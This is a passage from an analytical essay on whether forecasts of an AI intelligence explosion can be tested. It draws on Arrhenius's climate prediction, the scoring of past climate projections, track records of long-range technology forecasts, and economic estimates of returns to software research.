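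In an early draft of their chapter on the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon listed Arrhenius among people who had reasoned usefully about the future from little data. They wrote that he had predicted the warming from a doubling of CO₂ to "within 2°C", but they cut the paragraph because they had no time to check their examples. The 2°C claim holds only against the top of the modern range, and he was about 3°C too high compared with the best estimate.

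In 2013 Muehlhauser asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look into Arrhenius's prediction of warming, as part of a wider study of attempts to plan decades ahead. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) contains their emails. Sinick thought the science was sound, but he noted that Arrhenius had badly underestimated future emissions, had expected warming to do good, and had been largely ignored. If people had believed him and burned more fuel to benefit humanity, they would have done more harm than good. Sinick concluded that the case should make people less confident that predicting the far future is useful, though he still found it a striking example of a controversial prediction that came true.

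He called these "surface impressions", and the closer study he planned does not appear in the published emails. One was mistaken. He thought Arrhenius had mostly left out how extra CO₂ would affect other influences on temperature, but Arrhenius included the water vapour feedback in his 1896 calculation and discussed the effect of retreating snow. In its summary of the project, MIRI wrote that Arrhenius had done "a surprisingly good job" with limited information, and that there were too few cases to draw confident conclusions.

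Sinick's verdict is fair as a judgement of how useful Arrhenius's forecasts were, but it combines forecasts of different kinds. Arrhenius was right that the Earth would warm if CO₂ doubled, and his estimate of how much was within about a factor of two. He was wrong by centuries about when CO₂ would double, and wrong altogether about whether people should welcome the warming. Someone could likewise be roughly right about what automated AI research would lead to and still be of little help to a government that needs to know when to prepare and for what.

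### How scientists test climate models

Climate scientists now have precise laboratory measurements of how much heat a gas absorbs at every relevant wavelength, which they once had to work out from moonlight. The most basic check on a climate model is whether its treatment of radiation agrees with this independently tested physics. But many processes, including those in clouds, are too small for a global model to represent directly, so modellers describe them with approximate formulas and adjustable numbers. Archer and Pierrehumbert call clouds the main uncertainty in modern models.

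Those adjustable numbers weaken the next check, a hindcast against the twentieth-century temperature record. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), point out that modellers do not always choose these numbers independently of the record. When they don't, a good match may partly reflect the choice of numbers.

The distant past offers a test over a much wider range of conditions. Geologists had inferred that the middle latitudes were 4 to 5°C cooler in the ice age, and Arrhenius's model implied that this much cooling would require CO₂ to fall to between 0.55 and 0.62 of its level in his day. He took that level to be 0.03%, so the range is 165 to 186 parts per million. Archer and Pierrehumbert give the true ice-age level as 180 to 200, which nobody in 1896 could have known. The prediction was good, though partly by luck, since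 his absorption data were wrong and CO₂ was not the only thing that cooled the Earth. Past climates are less well documented than the twentieth century's, because researchers have to reconstruct temperatures from traces such as fossils and old snow lines.

The best test is to compare an old projection with observations made after its publication, because the modellers could not have adjusted the model to fit them. The comparison needs to cover a long period, since several years of unusually warm or cold weather can hide the underlying trend.

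### Seventeen old projections

A climate projection can fail because the modeller misjudges either how strongly the climate responds or how much people will emit. Scientists separate these two errors using forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²).

Suppose a model projects 1.0°C of warming from a forcing of 2.0 W/m². People emit less than the modeller assumed, so the forcing reaches only 1.5 W/m² and the Earth warms by 0.75°C. The forecast was 0.25°C too high, but the modelled response was right, because both the model and the Earth warmed by 0.5°C for each W/m². A second model might project 0.75°C from a forcing of 1.0 W/m². Its temperature forecast is correct, but its response is 50% too strong, so its later forecasts will probably be wrong.

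| | Forcing | Warming | Warming per W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.0 | 1.0°C | 0.5°C |
| Second model | 1.0 | 0.75°C | 0.75°C |
| What happened | 1.5 | 0.75°C | 0.5°C |

Hausfather and colleagues apply this idea to real projections. They multiply the warming per unit of forcing by 3.7 W/m², the forcing from a doubling of CO₂, to get what they call the implied transient climate response:

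$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

In the example, this is 1.85°C for the first model and for the Earth, and about 2.8°C for the second model.

They searched the literature for early papers with projections of both temperature and CO₂, and found 14 projections in eleven papers. Adding the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports brought the total to 17, published from 1970 to 2001. They left the fourth report, from 2007, out of the main analysis because too little time had passed. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication until 2017 or until the projection ended. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

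| | Temperature alone | Temperature relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observations | 10 | 14 |
| Warming or response too strong | 4 | 2 |
| Warming or response too weak | 3 | 1 |
| Average skill score | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The best-known projection that the correction improves is the one James Hansen of NASA and colleagues published in 1988, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress. Their middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%. It also assumed that forcing would increase 27% faster than it did, mainly because it overestimated methane and the industrial gases called halocarbons. Together, these figures imply that the model warmed about a fifth too much for a given increase in forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error. The correction raises the scenario's skill score from 0.48 to 0.79.

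But the correction left the average score unchanged, because other projections lost as much as Hansen's gained. The score of one projection from 1970 fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Like several other models of that decade, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly, with no delay while the oceans take up heat, so its response was too strong. It also left out every influence except CO₂, so its forcing was too weak. These errors offset each other, as Arrhenius's had, so the temperature forecast was fairly accurate.

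The increase from 10 to 14 may come partly from wider margins of error, which make it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Several of the corrected comparisons have wider margins because scientists know past forcing less precisely than past temperature. The 17 projections are also not fully independent, since three of them are scenarios from the same 1988 model.

Even with these reservations, the record is impressive, especially for the 1970s. Scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for decades, so someone who extrapolated the recent trend would have predicted more cooling or no change. The modellers correctly predicted warming from the physics. This supports Masrani's distinction between laws and trends better than anything in his appendix.

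The evaluation has held up so far. *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, in the IPCC's 2021 report, repeated the comparison for a selection of the projections, using a newer temperature record extending to 2020. This is more an update than an independent evaluation. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, said the original results give more confidence that models are right "for mostly the right reasons", but noted that real uncertainty about climate sensitivity remains.

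### What a good score can confirm

Philosophers of science have long warned against reading too much into such agreement. In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in the journal *Science* that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system to be true. Such a system is never closed, so modellers may always have left out some influence. Different models can also produce the same output. They accepted that a successful prediction confirms a model, but only partially.

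Among the projections from the 1970s, a model with two offsetting errors produced nearly the same temperatures as one without them. Comparing temperature with forcing exposed the errors, but this comparison could miss other pairs of offsetting errors.

The philosopher Wendy Parker draws a different lesson, proposing that climate scientists ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. They already know that their models are false in many details, so it makes little sense to ask whether a good match with observations shows that a model is true. The scores of Hausfather and colleagues are good evidence that climate models are adequate for projecting global average temperature over a few decades, but much weaker evidence about rainfall in a single country.

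Parker's standard is looser in one respect and stricter in another than a general demand for validation. A model of AI research that leaves out most of what happens inside a company may still be adequate for estimating how much more efficient software will become in the next two years. Even if its estimate proved accurate, that would not show the model is adequate for predicting what happens once AI systems do all the research.

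### What corresponds in AI research

The parts of a climate projection have counterparts in a forecast of an intelligence explosion, but some of these are much weaker than others.

| In climate science | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Physical laws, such as conservation of energy | Regularities in how AI improves with research and compute | Nobody has derived them from laws, so they may stop holding |
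| Forcing | Growth in research input | AI progress itself increases the input |
| Climate sensitivity | Returns to research (r) | Estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion |
| Ice ages and warmer periods | Economic growth, human science, the evolution of intelligence | In none of them did machines do the research |
| Decades of scored projections | A short record of forecasts of AI progress | No projection yet covers fully automated research |

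The largest difference is that climate forecasts rest on physical law. Arrhenius could use conservation of energy before he had good data, which is why his framework outlasted his estimate of warming. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion have no comparable law for predicting how much harder the next improvement in an algorithm will be. Physics does limit computing, but those limits are of little help in predicting how quickly AI systems could approach them.

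The separation of forcing from response transfers more easily. Suppose someone forecasts that cumulative research input will double twice by a certain date and that software efficiency will double three times. Companies then invest less than expected, input doubles once, and efficiency doubles one and a half times. The dated forecast fails, but the forecaster was right that r is 1.5. Forecasters could account for pauses in development more fairly by correcting for actual input than by moving the deadline.

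This kind of correction becomes harder once AI systems do much of the research. Scientists can measure the forcing from a given amount of CO₂ in watts, whoever emitted it. No comparable unit exists for adding up the work of people and AI systems, so a forecaster who overestimated r could always claim that the AI systems had contributed less research than expected. The correction that Hausfather and colleagues use also assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing. It worked badly for a Hansen scenario in which forcing stopped growing after 2000, while actual forcing kept rising. An intelligence explosion would be much further from proportional, since each improvement would increase the research effort behind the next.

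The climate has feedback too. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees through effects such as extra water vapour, the total is

$$\text{total warming} = \frac{\text{direct warming}}{1 - f}$$

which has the same form as Yudkowsky's sum for k below 1. Archer and Pierrehumbert say that water vapour about doubles the effect of CO₂, which corresponds to an f of 0.5. Raising f to 0.6 would increase the total from 2 to 2.5 times the direct warming. That is a serious difference, but the Earth would still settle at a new temperature. Like k, f would have to reach 1 before the total grew without limit.

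Climate scientists who disagree about sensitivity expect different amounts of warming, but every value in the likely range leads to warming that eventually stops. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion disagree about whether r is above 1. Equally precise measurements would therefore settle less about AI than about the climate, unless they showed that r was clearly above or below 1.

Forecasters of an intelligence explosion also have no past example comparable to the one Arrhenius had. He could cite fossils of plants and animals from a time when the Arctic was 8 or 9°C warmer, so he knew that the Earth could reach such temperatures. The blog reader's point about Swedish summers is weak, because we can learn little about a warmer planet from one hot day.

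Häggström is therefore right that the lack of a direct test does not disqualify a forecast, but Sumpter is also right that not being disqualified is little reason to believe it. Research on intelligence explosions today is closer to Arrhenius's work in 1896 than to modern climate science, and even Arrhenius had a firmer foundation, in physics, to build on.

A long time also passed between his calculation and a tested one. According to Archer and Pierrehumbert, nobody combined correct absorption data with a sound multilayer model of the atmosphere until the early 1960s. The first projections that Hausfather and colleagues could score were published in 1970, and scoring them required decades of later temperature data. The Earth warmed slowly enough for scientists to compare their projections with observations, correct them and publish new ones while most of the expected change still lay ahead.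 An intelligence explosion would allow far less time for this, so most of any comparable record would have to come from AI progress before it begins.

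## How long-range technology forecasts have fared

People have been forecasting other technologies and world politics for much longer than they have been forecasting AI. How often they were right about events decades away should affect how much we initially trust forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Several researchers have tried to measure this track record, but scoring old forecasts fairly is much harder than collecting famous hits and misses.

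### Sinick's study of planning decades ahead

The study that Muehlhauser commissioned from Jonah Sinick in 2013 started from the objection that, even if AI is fairly likely to arrive later this century, people may be unable to know so far in advance what to do about it. Sinick was to examine past attempts to plan decades ahead and work out what separated the successes from the failures. He and Muehlhauser agreed beforehand to publish their emails, which show one of Sinick's verdicts changing.

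That verdict concerned *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resource depletion with a reputation as a failed prophecy of doom. In the emails that Muehlhauser and Sinick published, Sinick wrote on 22 June that the project looked doomed from the start. He said that the authors were very young, that only one had a strong record, and that they seemed to have overlooked the obvious point that people can replace one scarce resource with another. He considered the investigation complete. Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis was actually wrong, since the authors' ages could not settle that.

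Sinick reversed himself on 7 July, after reading most of the book. Its fourth chapter discusses substitution at length, and the book explicitly disclaims specific predictions. Its core claim is that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. This conditional forecast has more than seventy years left to run, so it can't yet be counted as a success or a failure. The longtermists whom Masrani criticises list the book among the failures, as Sinick would have done if he had stopped in June.

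Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, believed that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression unless society took countermeasures. In 1949 he warned Walter Reuther, head of the United Automobile Workers. Sinick thought Wiener's views were naive because Wiener seemed to ignore how markets adjust, and saw him as a "hedgehog", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for someone who relies on one big idea. Sinick also doubted that Wiener had made a falsifiable prediction. Wiener gave no date, so nobody can say that the prediction has failed, and MIRI noted in its summary that the crisis may still come.

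Norman Rasmussen's 1975 report on the safety of nuclear power plants is easier to score, because he gave a rate of one core damage accident in 20,000 years of reactor operation. When the accident at Three Mile Island happened four years later, reactors had run for only about 500 years in total. If Rasmussen's rate was right, the chance of at least one accident by then was

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{500} \approx 2.5\%$$

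If the true rate was one accident in 500 years, the chance of an accident was about 63%, so the accident favours the higher rate by a Bayes factor of about 25. However, Rasmussen had not analysed the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island, so the problem may be that he left out the relevant case more than that he miscalculated. Sinick set the report aside because it was too specialised and contained a huge number of small predictions instead of a few prominent ones. Having many small predictions is an advantage for measuring accuracy, though.

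Muehlhauser and Salamon had once listed the physicist Leo Szilard among the successes. In 1936 Szilard had his patent on the nuclear chain reaction kept secret so that the Nazis would not learn of it. Sinick gave him little credit as a forecaster, because anything that releases a huge amount of concentrated energy can obviously serve as a weapon. Szilard also needed little foresight to distrust the Nazis, since he was a Jewish refugee from them.

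Together with Arrhenius, these are nearly all the cases that Sinick reached a view on. He gave up on several others, including China's one-child policy, because he could not establish their effects. Even a longer list chosen this way would not have given a success rate, because forgotten forecasts had no chance of being included. Three of the cases came from a paragraph of apparent successes that Muehlhauser and Salamon had cut from their chapter, and *The Limits to Growth* came up because it was notorious.

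### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser later joined Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and looked for whole collections of forecasts in place of famous examples. He wanted to know how accurate forecasts tend to be when they look at least ten years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that he could learn little from the collections he found, for seven reasons:

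1. **Vague wording.** In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Nobody can say how accurate a reliable forecast has to be, or whether a chess program has a high IQ.
2. **Missing data.** A forecast from 1980 put 400 cities above a million inhabitants by 2000. That sounds precise, but sources disagree about what a city is, and the ones he had gave no figures for exactly that year.
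3. **No stated confidence.** Getting half of one's forecasts right is a good result for someone who was 50% sure of each and a terrible one for someone who was 90% sure.
4. **No baseline.** Anyone can be right by predicting the obvious. To see whether forecasters did better than that, a reviewer needs a comparison, such as a poll from the same time or a simple extrapolation of the trend.
5. **Weak incentives.** The organisers of even the best-known exercises seem never to have gone back to check, so the participants had little reason to strive for accuracy.
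6. **Unclear causes.** Hardly any study assigned forecasters to different methods at random, so when one group did better, nobody could tell why.
7. **Doubtful relevance.** The old questions and methods may be too different from a grant-maker's own forecasts for the results to carry over.

Muehlhauser also paid for a new study by researchers who had already scored a large collection of forecasts, but its results were hard to interpret too. The study treated every forecast as a claim about the year something would first happen, which gave odd results for forecasts about something else.

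These problems reflect poor record-keeping more than they show that foresight is impossible, so they are no reason to trust or distrust long-range forecasts. Someone who forecasts an intelligence explosion today can avoid the first four by defining the event, naming the data that will settle whether it happened, giving a probability and recording what a simple extrapolation would predict. Chan and colleagues put off defining an explosion precisely, so they have not yet solved the first problem.

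### Scored reviews of technology forecasts

A few reviewers scored old forecasts anyway. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did little better than anyone else, and knowledge of the field made no difference. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which fits Arrhenius's mistake in thinking that people should welcome a warmer world.

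Wise's forecasters wrote before computers existed. Herman Kahn, a military strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his co-author Anthony Wiener looked further ahead in *The Year 2000* (1967), which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each innovation on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay".

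About 45 of the 100 forecasts were judged correct. The best included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives. Results differed widely by field, with about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication judged correct.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they probably were that confident. Right after the 100 forecasts, they listed 25 "less likely" ones, which they called even bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of 5 to 1, is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the 100 forecasts on the main list were more probable than that. If so, they were right about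 half as often as they expected. Muehlhauser adds that many of the items were vague, and that without a poll from 1967 nobody can tell how difficult they were.

The economist Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, saw a pattern in the Hudson Institute's errors. A forecaster in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far more change than happened. Electronics was the one large area where the same method would have predicted too little. Wise, however, had found that people who predicted change were about as accurate as people who predicted none, so the tendency to expect too much may not be general.

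The record's implications for AI therefore depend on the comparison group. Of the forecasts that forecasters considered very likely, about 45% came true across technology in general, compared with 80% in computers and communication. An intelligence explosion would happen in computing, but the successful forecasts in that field were mostly that existing machines would become cheaper and more common. I. J. Good's forecast was of a different kind, so the 80% rate is poor evidence that he was right.

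### Selection in predictions of AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed predictions of when AI would reach the human level. According to Muehlhauser's 2013 article for MIRI, they argued that experts do badly at this kind of task because they get no feedback and the situation keeps changing. The 95 dated predictions in their database supported this. Experts disagreed widely, and their dates resembled those of non-experts and earlier predicted dates that had already passed. The most common prediction was that AI would reach the human level 15 to 25 years after it was made.

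The database is probably biased, as Muehlhauser points out, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so in public. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers expect it within 20 years. If 40% of them publish a date but only 4% of the others do, the published record contains 40 early dates and 36 later ones, so a view held by a tenth of the field looks like the majority view. When the early dates pass without AI, this shows that the people who published them were wrong, but it is little evidence about everyone else.

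A 1973 survey had a more representative sample than most. Its respondents most often predicted that computers would take "more than 50 years" to show intelligence at the adult human level. That was right if, as most people think, no computer had done so by 2023. But it was also a safe answer, because it covered any date after 2023.

Experts can also underestimate the pace of progress. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would defeat the human world champion. One gave the correct year, 1997. Thirteen expected it sooner, 28 later, and one said never. Kurzweil, who extended the trend in the programs' performance, was almost exactly right. Chess was an unusually favourable case for forecasting, though, because programs had improved steadily for two decades and everyone agreed on what counted as success. In 2013 Muehlhauser knew of no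 other software trend that had been so regular for so long, and of no measure on which a given score would clearly mean that human-level AI had arrived.

### Specialists and generalists over 25 years

Philip Tetlock asked people for probabilities and gave them the same questions, so the forecasts he collected avoid several of the problems on Muehlhauser's list. His best-known study, published in 2005, was of political experts. In a 2015 book he wrote that their accuracy had declined toward chance five years out, and that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. He had also collected some forecasts that looked 25 years ahead, which he could not score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

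Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and his co-authors, measures how well the forecasters separated the events that happened from those that did not. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

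| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists lost almost no accuracy over 25 years. On average they gave North Korea a 72% chance of openly acquiring nuclear weapons and Taiwan 1%, compared with 52% and 7% from the generalists. Specialists on borders were no better than generalists. Wise's finding that expertise hardly matters therefore does not always hold. The commentator Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps when causes are regular but not obvious. A country needs particular materials, engineering and motives to build a bomb, while borders change for many different reasons. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion can list some things it would need, such as automated research and enough compute, but they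 do not agree on what would be sufficient.

These scores depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose. Tetlock and colleagues picked things that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance", and 65% of all the answers were zero. Everyone would have scored close to 1 if the questions had covered only countries like Norway. Iran was harder. The specialists gave it a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power, and it had not become one by 2022. If every case had been as difficult, the specialists' advantage would have nearly vanished. The researchers admit to "loading the methodological dice" and suggest that sceptics and optimists take turns choosing the questions in future studies.

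In 1997 they also asked about the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years. The specialists put it at 11% and the generalists at 18%, so the specialists scored better when no war came. A war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. The outcome doesn't show whose estimate was better, because even if the true risk was 5% a year, there was a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of no nuclear war in 25 years.

### How slow a direct check is

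The same problem affects any event that happens once or never. Suppose one forecaster gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance of starting in any given year and another gives it 10%. A year without an explosion has a probability of 0.99 if the first is right and 0.90 if the second is, so it favours the first by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The factors multiply from year to year, and the number of years n needed to reach a Bayes factor of 20 follows from

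$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{n} = 20, \quad \text{so } n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln 1.1} \approx 31$$

A sceptic would have to wait about 31 years for fairly strong evidence against someone whose estimate was ten times higher. Smaller disagreements take much longer to settle.

| Yearly chances compared | Years without the event for a Bayes factor of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% and 50% | 4 |
| 1% and 10% | 31 |
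| 5% and 10% | 55 |
| 1% and 2% | 295 |

The wait would also probably end early if the higher estimate is right. At 10% a year, the average wait for an explosion is ten years, and the chance of going all 31 years without one is about 4%. An explosion in any year would favour the higher estimate by a factor of 10, enough to offset the evidence from about 24 years without one.

Engineers and insurers get around this problem by pooling similar cases. Thirty-one similar reactors supply as much evidence in one year as a single reactor does in 31, which is how the nuclear industry had accumulated 500 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion can't do the same because they have only one world to observe. Counting AI companies as separate cases would not help much, since they use similar methods and hardware, and an explosion at one would change the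 situation for all the others.

The calculation assumes a constant yearly chance, which few forecasters believe in. The six decades since Good's article are very strong evidence against a steady 10% a year, but they hardly count against someone who expects an explosion only after AI systems do most AI research, because that has not happened yet. Once it does, a check could be quicker than the table suggests, because the claims are bolder. If one person gives an 80% chance of an explosion within five years of full automation and another gives 5%, five years without one would favour the second forecast by a factor of 0.95/0.20, or nearly 5.

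### Why short-range skill may not carry over

Because long-range forecasts take so long to check, one option is to identify people who forecast well over short periods and trust their long-range forecasts too. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A chart that Open Philanthropy reproduced from the project's final report shows that ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. The best forecasters, called superforecasters, did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as they were four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over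 longer periods, but the chart covers only one year, so it can't show how accurate superforecasters would be over 20.

A forecaster can also be right for years with the wrong model. Suppose some measure of AI capability starts at 1. In one model, it doubles every year without limit, and in another, it follows an S-curve that levels off at 1,000.

| Years | Unlimited doubling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
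| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

For the first five years the models differ by at most about 3%, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI progress, so both would get excellent scores. By year 15 they differ by a factor of more than 30. Vipul Naik, whose comments Sinick passed on to Muehlhauser, made a similar point about *The Limits to Growth*. He said that people build models to fit the near future and make their bold claims about later years, so early success is weak evidence for those claims. He thought it would be better evidence if a model's predictions improved over time.

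The nuclear specialists are the best counterexample, since they were ahead after five years and still ahead after 25. But what a country needs to build a bomb hardly changed between 1988 and 2022, so knowledge that was useful at the start stayed useful. Forecasters who have done well on AI progress did so while people led the research, and an intelligence explosion would begin after people had stopped leading it.

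Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that superforecasters and specialists still disagreed about AI at the end of the 2022 tournament on extinction risks. The superforecasters had the better record on short-range questions, while the specialists knew more about the subject, so which group to believe depends partly on how far to trust short-range skill. Tetlock's 25-year results favour subject knowledge in one field but not in the other, so they do not settle the choice for AI.

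## Whether the strength of the feedback can be measured in advance

Track records do not show whose judgement about AI to trust, so some researchers have tried to measure the feedback itself. Yudkowsky represented it with a multiplication factor, k, but had no figures for AI research. Several groups have now estimated a related number for software, the returns to research (r). Their central estimates range from about 0.3 to 3.5, on both sides of the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

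### How research turns into progress

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard model in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. Let A be the quality of the software. If developers can reach the same performance with half the compute, A has doubled. Let I be the research input, such as the number of researchers. The growth rate of A is then

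$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

where θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.

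Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of I gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is above 1. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. With λ = 0.8, it takes 1.15 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the totals are:

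| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three doublings (8 times better) | 2.6 months | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| Ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) | 5.8 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Infinitely many doublings | 7.7 months | never | never |

Physical limits would stop the accelerating series before it reached infinity. A study that measures r as 1, give or take 0.2, cannot rule out any of the three columns, although they describe very different futures. The first few months after automation would not show which column is right either, because the software becomes eight times better almost as fast in one case as in another.

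Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a example that counts research papers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only when each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last.

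Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times better within a year. The speed of an explosion also depends on more than r. Halving both exponents in the example above, to λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, leaves r at 1.2, but each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times. These lower exponents may be more realistic, because a λ of 1.2 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace.

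### Estimates from chess programs and research papers

The same equation describes research by people, so researchers can estimate r before AI systems take over. There is a simple shortcut if software improves at a steady rate. The growing difficulty must then exactly offset the growing research input, so that β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. Therefore

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

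where g stands for a growth rate. In the United States from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27 for the economy as a whole.

Erdil and colleagues found that the evidence for this result is weak. Productivity and research both rose so smoothly that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. They could not rule out, at the usual significance level, that the measured research had no effect on productivity. The data came from the same economists whose semiconductor figures Thorstad uses to argue against an intelligence explosion. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other fields in the economists' study.

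The shortcut also failed badly for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers publish unusually detailed records. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, which is above the threshold for an explosion. But neither grew steadily. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to 255 measurements, they estimated r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This better estimate is a little over one standard error below the threshold.

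For four other kinds of software they had only an average rate of progress, and they counted the authors of published papers to measure research input:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
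| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

With one data point per field, the result depends partly on what the researchers assumed beforehand. They started with an even chance that r was above 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrowed this range a great deal, so they were in a better position than the forecaster in Sumpter's case, who has only a prior. For linear programming, however, the chance that r exceeds 1 hardly moved from even.

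Eth and Davidson relied mainly on the computer vision estimate and judged r to be roughly between 1 and 4. They then made an informed guess that lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments, and that growth would not continue in a software explosion. They still concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if companies fully automated the research and nobody slowed it down.

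Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Using counts of papers on natural language processing and deep learning, they got a higher central estimate than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and the whole 90% interval was above 1. But a count of papers is a poor measure of the work done by people who train models at AI companies, so they also tried a more direct measure of research input and got a different result.

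### What OpenAI's growth implies

For this second estimate, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. They put the continuous annual growth rate at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. At these rates, efficiency triples each year, compute grows 3.7-fold and staff grows 2.3-fold.

To combine compute and staff into one research input, they needed a weight for each. In a competitive market, a company spends in proportion to what each input contributes, so they looked at how OpenAI divided its money. In 2024 it spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. Counting only research staff and including their shares in the company, among other adjustments, raises this to about 75%. They took the average, 67%, which gives

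$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

The value of 0.96 is just below the threshold, but it assumes that compute grows with the workforce, which would not happen in a software explosion. With these weights, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding experimental compute multiplies research input by only 2^0.33, a 26% increase. The effective value is then 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32.

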